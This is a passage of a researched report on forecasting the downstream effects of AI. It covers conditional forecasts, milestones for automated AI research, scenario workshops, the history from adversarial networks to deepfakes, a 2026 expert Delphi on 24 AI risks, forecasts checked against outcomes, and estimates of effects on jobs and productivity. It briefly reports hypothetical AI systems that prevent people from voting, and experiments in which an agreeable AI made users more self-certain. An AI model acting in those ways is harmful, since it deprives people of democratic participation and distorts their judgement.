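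Bits measure how much the forecast changes, but an assessor also needs to know whether that change would alter a decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that the annulled election would cost $100 million and a safeguard that prevents it costs $15 million. At a 10% risk the expected loss is $10 million, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. If the milestone occurs, the expected loss rises to $20 million, and buying the safeguard saves $5 million. The milestone has a 30% chance of occurring, so learning whether it occurs is worth $1.5 million, provided the answer comes early enough to act on. The answer would be worth nothing if the safeguard cost $25 million, which is too much even if the milestone occurs, or $5 million, which is worth paying even if it doesn't, although it would carry the same 0.03 bits in both cases.

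### How the trees performed

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

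The scores were still low. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, slightly less than the invented milestone above. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Only eight people gave these ratings, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

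The ranking depends on the ultimate question as well. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that near-term economic effects and many advances in capability did little to explain why people disagreed about extinction. Those effects may still matter a great deal to workers and regulators. An assessor who wants to know about jobs or elections should make that the ultimate question in the tree and expect different milestones to rank highest.

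### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A forecast that harm is more likely if a milestone occurs doesn't imply that the milestone causes the harm. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little to reduce the risk of death.

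The election example can work the same way. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the cost of training AI collapses. Cheap training would help companies build the campaign agent and would separately help propagandists build their own tools.

| | Training costs collapse | Training costs don't collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of the milestone | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of the harm | 25% | 5% |

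If the milestone has no influence on the harm within each column, the totals are still the same as before: 30% for the milestone, 10% for the harm, 20% for the harm if the milestone occurs and 5.7% if it doesn't. A government that read these forecasts as causal might ban the agent and expect the risk to fall from 10% to 5.7%. But the risk would stay at 10%, because the ban would not change the cost of training.

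The milestone would still be useful as a warning, even if it didn't cause the outcome. The conditional forecast can therefore help in deciding when to prepare, but it isn't good enough for deciding what to prevent. One partial remedy is to name the suspected common cause and ask for the forecast twice, first assuming the cause is present and then assuming it is absent. Here the forecaster would answer 25% with the cause and 5% without it, whether or not the milestone occurred, so the milestone's apparent effect would disappear.

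The arrows in Cremer and Whittlestone's maps are meant as causal claims. McCaslin and colleagues did not require this of their trees. A conditional forecast combines what an event reveals about a risk with how the event changes that risk, and one may raise the estimate while the other lowers it. Their experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if a "warning shot" came by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a warning shot suggests AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered that question, and that in another study a similar group expected the risk to be lower after escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great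 damage.

### What AI researchers would watch for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, who were asked which milestones would change their minds about AI that does AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

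Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews. Field and colleagues give these counts:

| Milestone | Times named | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, including long tasks done unaided | 8 | 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| Existence proofs | 5 | An AI trains a smaller model almost entirely by itself |
| Growth in research labour | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Measured uplift | 3 | Researchers work ten times as fast with AI |
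| Companies keeping their best models to themselves | 2 | Very advanced systems that only staff can use |

One researcher called losing the ability to understand how a model works a major milestone, but no count is given for it. The other counts are rough because the sample wasn't random, only one person worked out the categories, and some categories overlap.

Coding ranked first because people can measure it. Several researchers cited the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One researcher at an AI company estimated that the horizon doubled every four months and needed about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would put that milestone in spring 2027. But in May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*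 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and at least one model had already reached that level. Without harder tasks, nobody may be able to confirm that a model has reached 40 hours.

Coding may also be the wrong skill to watch. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected AI to develop the second ability later. A system could therefore pass every coding milestone and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. Two researchers thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. One at a large technology company said they would take the prospect of runaway progress more seriously if models got better at judging ideas in fields outside their training. Few of the other milestones directly test the ability to judge ideas.

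Some of the milestones would also come too late, because the change will already have happened by the time companies no longer need researchers. Others might stay hidden. Of the 20 people with a clear view on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only a fifth expected a public release.

### How milestones fail

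If a milestone is vaguely worded, two people can watch the same events and disagree about whether anyone has reached it. Cremer and Whittlestone define high-level machine intelligence as requiring only the abilities of an average adult. An earlier survey used the same term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A headline about "high-level machine intelligence" could refer to either event, and the two could be decades apart.

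Precise wording also has a drawback. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk people care about. McCaslin's question writers dealt with this by imagining cases in which a draft question would resolve as yes although nothing important had happened, or as no although something had. For one question, they gave up on measurable criteria. An expert had proposed, as a milestone, AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This keeps the original meaning but makes the answer depend on one man's judgement.

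A fluke can meet any milestone that requires something to happen only once, as the computer-written book of 1984 showed. Existence proofs are especially vulnerable to this. If a system succeeds at a task 2% of the time and a laboratory tries it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 64%. A report of that success would be true, but it would be weak evidence of what the system can usually do. Asking for a success rate on new tasks, with every attempt counted, removes most of the problem. A single success can still matter if it shows that something many people thought impossible can be done.

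Systems can also pass a benchmark without much changing in practice. The biosecurity forecasters expected risk to rise if models matched top virologists on a written test, and by 2025 leading models were outscoring expert virologists on such a test. The company Active Site then ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped people with real laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may not hold for the systems of late 2026. But it measured something much closer to the harm than a written test does, and the forecasters said they would double their estimate of the risk if a repeat found a fivefold uplift.

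The same remedy is available for research automation. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to measure directly how much AI speeds up their own staff, and called this "the actual thing that we all care about". This speedup is harder to measure than a benchmark score, and outsiders have to rely on the companies to report it honestly.

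## Scenarios, expert panels and their record

Milestone maps and conditional forecasts both start from an event that somebody already thinks is worth watching. Scenario exercises are one way to find such events. When the list grows too long, expert panels help decide which risks deserve money and attention first.

### How a scenario exercise runs

The organisers begin by choosing an advance and the people it may affect. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, chose devices that record a touch, edit it and replay it elsewhere, such as a garment that delivers a hug from a distant partner. They held three workshops with 24 people in all: six potential users, six specialists in fields such as law, psychology and dance, and twelve researchers who work on touch technology. The workshops followed a procedure called Future Ripples.

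Participants first look for weak signals, which are small signs today of a change that may grow. Each potential user brought two from their own life or work. The group turned them into "what if" questions and voted for one. The organisers then reworded it to fit the technology more closely. The later workshops reused signals from the first, so the specialists had more time for criticism and remedies.

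Next, participants write down what would follow if the answer were yes, arranging the consequences in concentric rings. An invented example is the question "What if physiotherapists treated patients with recorded touch?" The first ring might contain cheaper treatment in remote areas. In the second, clinics might buy recordings from a few admired therapists, and in the third, fewer trainees might learn the craft by hand. A similar worry about how to record expert touch without eroding apprenticeship came up in Wu and colleagues' workshops.

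The last stage is deciding what to do. The first group voted for the consequences with the most impact and plotted them on a graph of likelihood against impact. The later groups filled in a chart of who would be affected and how people could respond. Wu and colleagues then compared the maps from five groups, which covered uses from medical care to online collaboration, and looked for problems specific to touch. One was consent, since a person who welcomes a hug today may not want a recording of it replayed next year. They matched each problem to the stage of recording, editing or replaying at which a designer could address it.

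A consequence in the third ring depends on three guesses, and its probability shrinks with each one, as it does with each link between a research result and its effect. If each guess had a 70% chance of being right, an invented figure, the chance that all three were right would be 34%. Readers tend not to notice this, because detail makes a story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people, including professional forecasters, often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that contains it. Even a scenario with a 3% chance can be useful if it draws attention to something that nobody had considered.

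### Who checks the scenarios

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed ten years of this work. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and narrowed 555 records to 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. They found about two such papers a year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 from 2024 alone. Of the 21 papers about AI, 20 date from 2022 or later.

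In 22 of the 59 papers, the main aim was to learn what users and other affected people need and value. Twelve helped marginalised groups imagine their own technologies, ten tried to provoke ethical reflection, and five explored how people perceive new devices. Only the remaining ten were mainly meant to anticipate threats, the use that matters most to someone assessing a discovery.

None of the five aims was to compare an earlier scenario with what happened later. Barnett and colleagues recorded how each paper evaluated its scenarios, but they describe only how many people judged them and what expertise those people had. Practitioners have a principled reason to omit the comparison, because they hold that scenarios prepare people for uncertainty and don't predict anything. Many of the papers are also too recent for such a comparison.

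A set of scenarios can still be scored. Suppose a workshop lists 40 possible harms from a new technology, and 10 serious harms occur over the next five years, six of which were on the list. The workshop foresaw 60% of the serious harms that occurred, and 15% of its list came true. Both figures matter because a group can foresee more harms by listing more, but eventually the list becomes too long for anyone to prepare for everything on it.

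Who takes part in the workshop also affects what gets onto the list. In 20% of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, people without professional training in the technology wrote all the scenarios. In another 27% they wrote scenarios with experts, and in 17% they judged scenarios that experts had written. Participants had full control of the process in only five papers.

### From adversarial networks to deepfakes

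In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal published *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D looks at an image x and estimates the probability that it is real. Training searches for

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, taken over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images high probabilities and fakes low ones. The generator lowers it by making fakes that the discriminator accepts. In theory the process ends when the fakes match the real images so well that the discriminator can only answer 50% every time. A way of making images that improves by defeating a detector was always likely to cause trouble for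 anyone who relied on detectors.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small images. They listed several possible extensions, including a version that lets the user steer the result with an input, but they didn't discuss misuse.

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" put the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos and posted them. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on the videos for the website Motherboard that December. The face-swapping code that spread under his name relied mainly on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, so the first deepfakes owed less to the 2014 discovery than people often assume. The discovery led more directly to DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into nude pictures. Its maker built it on a published adversarial network of the steerable kind that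 Goodfellow and colleagues had listed as an extension.

Some warnings about faked video came early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that grew out of an Oxford workshop in February 2017, included a scenario in which realistic videos show heads of state making inflammatory remarks they never made. Later in 2018, a paper on deepfakes by the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described sexual exploitation as well as political deception. It also predicted a "liar's dividend", in which people caught on genuine recordings would be able to dismiss them as fakes.

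Much of the early worry about deepfakes was political, and researchers later wrote scenarios about their use in elections. That danger was real, but elections were not the most common use. The company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and 96% of them were pornography made without the subject's consent.

Predicting the common use required little technical insight. People had been making fake nude pictures of celebrities with photo-editing software for years, and the new tools mainly reduced the skill and time involved. A workshop that included women who had been targeted would probably have put this use near the top of its list.

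Its eventual scale was much harder to foresee. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that fake intimate images made without consent increased 17-fold (by 1,600%) between 2023 and 2025. The figure comes from AI100, a study for which Stanford University convenes an international panel every five years. The surge began six years after the Reddit videos, once image generators had become cheap and easy to use.

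Lawmakers were also slow. A few American states acted from 2019, but the first federal law against publishing such images, the Take It Down Act, dates from May 2025. It covers both real and AI-generated pictures, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain passed a law in 2025 against creating the images as well as sharing them. The European Union has acted at an earlier stage, through its rules on AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, amendments to those rules add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

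Experts had publicly described this harm by 2018, but only after the first victims had appeared, and the main laws took about another seven years. Better foresight might have helped in 2014, but the delay after 2018 came mostly from slowness in responding to a known harm.

### Harms listed by language models

Language models can write scenarios far faster than a workshop can. Only two of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed used them for this, and one of the two was by three of the same researchers. That paper, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), used GPT-4 to write short stories about harms from generative AI in the media, and then to rewrite each story as if the EU's rule that AI-made content must carry a label were in force. 234 people rated the stories for severity, plausibility and other qualities. The raters thought the rule would reduce harms to work and well-being but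 would do little for social cohesion or security. Their ratings measure reactions to stories in which GPT-4 had already written whether the rule worked.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested the output more directly in *AHA!*, which presents a system for anticipating harms of AI. The system combines the ways a planned use of AI could go wrong with the people it could affect. It turns each combination into a short, unfinished story, and a language model or a paid participant completes it by describing a harm. The researchers examined 4,113 harms for five planned uses. The participants and the model together produced a more diverse set than either did alone.

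Diversity is useful because people in a workshop often think alike. But the researchers did not test whether the harms on the list later occurred. A list with thousands of entries may well include most of what eventually happens, even if only a tiny share of its entries come true. Someone still has to rank the entries, which is the usual reason for convening a panel.

### The 2026 Delphi on 24 risks

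The largest recent attempt at such a ranking comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its partners. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

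Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. If an expert gave the levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points, the risk's expected severity would be 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5, or 3.35. The catastrophic level meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something harder to quantify, such as democracy.

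These five risks came out as the most severe if governments and companies add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
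| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within this table means very little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for racing between developers. The chance stayed above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and was at least 5% for all 24.

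There are several reasons not to take these startling numbers at face value. The threshold combines very different events. An expert who added up years of financial losses and one who imagined an engineered pandemic could both put points on the top level. Categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The 24 percentages therefore can't be combined into an overall risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if 18 risks of 10% were independent, but 21.5% if the smaller risks only came true together with the largest one. The researchers did not ask for an overall risk, and they warn against inferring one.

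The percentages are also averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophes. If eight out of ten people say 5% and the other two say 80%, the average is 20%, even though none of them gave that estimate.

The researchers reached 826 people by direct invitation or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. People who study a risk and volunteer to answer questions about it may worry about it more than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse event, the death of around 800 million people. The public might also answer differently. In Pew Research Center surveys that Infobae cites from the AI100 report, 56% of experts but only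 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Even within the panel, the ranking depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them from the full list of 24, but twentieth by severity.

The panel's findings on vulnerability and responsibility may be more reliable. Experts generally thought users and the public were highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" (5), 81% of the combinations of risk and group reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). The scale accounts for some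 of this gap, because anyone who would have given a rating above 5 had to answer 5. But the agreement about extreme vulnerability was probably real, because only answers of 4 or 5 fall within one point of a median of 5, while a median of 3 allows anything from 2 to 4.

None of this shows whether the panel is right. Later rounds of a Delphi study remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, but they may also lead panelists to agree on a mistake. The forecasts run to 2030, and many of the harms that are harder to count will be difficult to score even then.

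### What forecasters chose to study in 2020

An earlier Delphi study shows what specialists thought was worth forecasting just before language models became consumer products. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to take part. Fifteen answered an open questionnaire about which questions and methods the field should prioritise, and 12 of them then rated the combined list from 1 to 5.

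| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to check forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| How well long-term forecasting can work | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| Whether to focus on capabilities or impact | 3.42 | 2.69 |
| Which new applications and services AI will make possible | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| How language processing affects AI capabilities | 3.34 | 3.21 |
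| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The question about new applications and services is the one most closely related to downstream effects. These experts thought it was hard to answer and less important than most of the others.

The low score for language processing reflects nine panelists' ratings of how much its effects on AI capabilities deserved study. It does not show that they expected language models to have little effect, and the question did not cover effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the score interesting given recent progress with language, but noted that specific questions tended to score lower than general ones. Language models still became the main route to new capabilities over the next few years, and a field that followed these ratings would have given them little attention.

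The panel's top priority was to learn how to check forecasts of AI progress, which the experts thought was possible. That priority looks better in hindsight because there are now enough resolved forecasts to begin checking.

### Forecasts of capability

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assessed the accuracy of his own and other people's forecasts. His assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), draws partly on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

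| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
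| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecaster did worse. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts came somewhat closer. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

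The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, which could take years. AI systems have reportedly solved hundreds of lesser open problems since the announcement.

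He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and on a steady exponential trend it would reach 32% after three more periods of the same length. Someone who expected another 2 points each period would predict 10%. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%.)

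The Forecasting Research Institute has reached a similar verdict. It says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be, because mathematics, programming and long tasks all depend on the same underlying progress, and a forecaster who was wrong about that trend would be wrong about all three. Todd also made only five formal forecasts on the panel, by his own account in a hurry, and three of the outcomes were within his stated range or on course to be. FrontierMath scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable either, because Epoch AI published a corrected version that month after finding errors in 42% of the problems. None of this explains why so many people erred in the same direction, and an assessor who relies on expert forecasts of capability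 should probably expect the real dates to be earlier than forecast.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has also done well. It describes an unusually fast route to human-level AI and, unlike most scenarios, gives dates and figures that readers can check. Its writers now estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it describes. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then.

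### Forecasts of effects

Revenue and use at work are intermediate measures between AI's capabilities and its effects on society. They show that people are buying and trying AI, but they don't measure what has changed as a result. There is much less to score on wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and they have been right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very quickly from the prediction that it would cause an upheaval in growth, jobs and daily life, which people tend to merge. He argues that the first has been correct, and that this makes the absence of an upheaval more puzzling.

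The third report of the AI100 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, appeared on 10 November 2026 and also gives a mixed picture. Each report answers the same 12 questions and compares its answers with those in the previous one, in this case from 2021. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main conclusions that few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. The panel says AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, all of which people had thought beyond its reach. Yet *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel as saying that AI "is not yet paying its way".

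The panel also concludes that AI-generated pictures, sound and video mean people can no longer generally trust a photograph or recording as evidence, as they could for a century. Chesney and Citron warned of roughly this in 2018, so their warning counts as a correct prediction about society, although the technology was already in use when they made it.

Much of the other evidence on effects comes from measuring them after they occur. Infobae describes two experiments from the AI100 report. In one, talking to an AI designed to agree with its users made them less willing to resolve conflicts and surer that they were right. In the other, the share of people who acted honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12% when they could hand a task to an AI and give it only a general goal, such as making more money. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they can be run only once there is a system to test.

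Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to AI. According to Infobae, the FBI put American losses from online crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year, and the AI100 panel attributes much of the increase to AI. But the FBI had reported a 33% rise the year before, so the total alone can't show how much AI added to growth already under way. Five years of losses at the 2025 rate would exceed the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used as their threshold for catastrophe, even if no single event seemed catastrophic.

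The forecasters deserve less credit than it seems for being right about the economy. A large economy usually changes little in a year or two, and predicting this doesn't require knowing which workers or firms a discovery will affect. The same forecasters also expected much weaker AI than they got. If they had known in 2025 how capable the systems of late 2026 would be, some might have wrongly predicted larger economic effects. Their errors about capability and about how quickly it changes the economy may have cancelled out. To keep one error from hiding the other, forecasters could estimate the effects of a stated level of capability.

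## Estimating effects on jobs and the economy

To estimate the economic effects of a stated level of capability, an assessor can begin with the tasks it touches. Suppose a new AI system can read a commercial contract and reliably flag unusual terms. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The assessor lists the jobs that involve checking contracts and finds that employers pay $20 billion a year in wages for this work. She then estimates exposure, the share of the work that the system could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Some contracts are too unusual for the system to handle, so she puts exposure at 60%, or $12 billion. Small offices check too few contracts to justify setting up the system, so it is worth buying for only half of the exposed work, and within five years employers use it for half of that, or $3 billion. The system halves the time the work takes, but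 buying the software and checking its output cost 20% of the old wages. The net saving is therefore 30% of $3 billion, or $0.9 billion a year.

The effect on jobs also depends on demand. At $100,000 a year each, $3 billion pays 30,000 people. If customers want the same number of contracts checked as before, employers now need only 15,000. But the price may fall by 30% along with the cost, and customers may then have more contracts checked. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of e, the number of workers needed is

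30,000 × 0.5 × 0.7^(−e)

That gives about 21,000 workers if the elasticity is 1 and 31,000 if it is 2. The same system could halve employment in contract checking or slightly increase it, depending on the elasticity, which is not a property of the AI system.

New tasks are harder to account for. Companies might hire people to negotiate over clauses that nobody used to read, but an assessor can only guess how many people they would hire. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu on where generative AI will create new work for people: "I don't think we know those yet".

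### Scoring exposure

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, was the best-known early attempt to estimate the risk of automation across a whole economy. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used those labels to train a statistical model, which estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

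This was an estimate of what would be technically possible, though many readers took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The roughly 20 million jobs that American employers added over the next ten years therefore don't refute it. But the estimate was fragile because tasks vary a lot within an occupation. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later used data on the tasks that individual workers do, they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%.

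Frey and Osborne's ranking has also held up poorly. They expected low-wage jobs to be the most vulnerable and put the risk for software developers and writers at about 4% each. Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues found in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that exposure to language models tended to rise with wages, and that jobs needing programming and writing were especially exposed.

Most of this group worked at OpenAI. They used a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three classes:

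- E0: the model would not save that much time.
- E1: the model could do it alone, through a chat page such as ChatGPT.
- E2: the model could do it only if somebody built additional software around it.

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks in those classes, the main measure is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E2 tasks get half weight to allow for the extra investment that the software needs. In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, β is 50%. Counting only the E1 tasks would give 30%, and giving E2 tasks full weight would give 70%.

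Average β across occupations was 30% by the human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. The 19% figure falls to 3% for the model without additional software and rises to 49% if developers build every useful tool.

The raters were used to judging the output of language models, but most had never done the jobs they were scoring. The method gave barbers fairly high exposure because it did not weight tasks by their importance to the job. The scores are based on models from early 2023, so they probably understate what current systems can do. By design, the measure does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

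### From tasks to national productivity

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, turned exposure into an estimate for the whole American economy. His formula is

productivity gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving

A version of Hulten's theorem implies that if a task accounting for 1% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, the same resources can produce about 0.1% more.

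Acemoglu used the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that 19.9% of work was exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of such work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives the affected share of GDP, 4.6%. He then averaged the results of two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, to estimate that AI would save 27% of labour costs. Labour made up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4% of their cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his estimate of the total gain in productivity over ten years.

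The other rows of this table use invented inputs:

| | Exposed | Of which used | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Wider use | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Twice the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 54% | 1.3% |
| Twice the exposure | 39.8% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 39.8% | 50% | 54% | 5.7% |

Even the last row adds less than 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with average American productivity growth of about 2% a year since 1947. The formula becomes less accurate when changes are this large. Acemoglu estimated a larger gain for GDP than for productivity, 1.1–1.6% over ten years according to MIT, because firms would also invest more. He thought even his productivity figure might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success.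 Much other work depends on context and has no such measure.

His critics thought the estimate was far too low. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discussed the first draft, which estimated a gain of 0.71% over ten years, and suggested that 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible. That would add up to about 7% over the decade, ten times the draft's estimate. A disagreement this large could in principle be about the inputs.

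*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the scope of Acemoglu's formula, a problem that changing the inputs cannot fix. The formula covers savings on work that people already do, and Acemoglu set aside the possibility that AI speeds up research and development, whether in AI itself or elsewhere. The essay argues that letting more scientific fields make advances with large amounts of computing power could alone double productivity growth. It gives no measurement to support this, but its criticism of the formula's scope is sound. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of the gains from savings on existing work under 2024 assumptions, but a poor measure of AI's total effect on the economy.

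Researchers cannot check the ten-year total before the mid-2030s, but they can already check the inputs. The best evidence comes from software, where AI has advanced furthest.

### How gains shrink before they reach users

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

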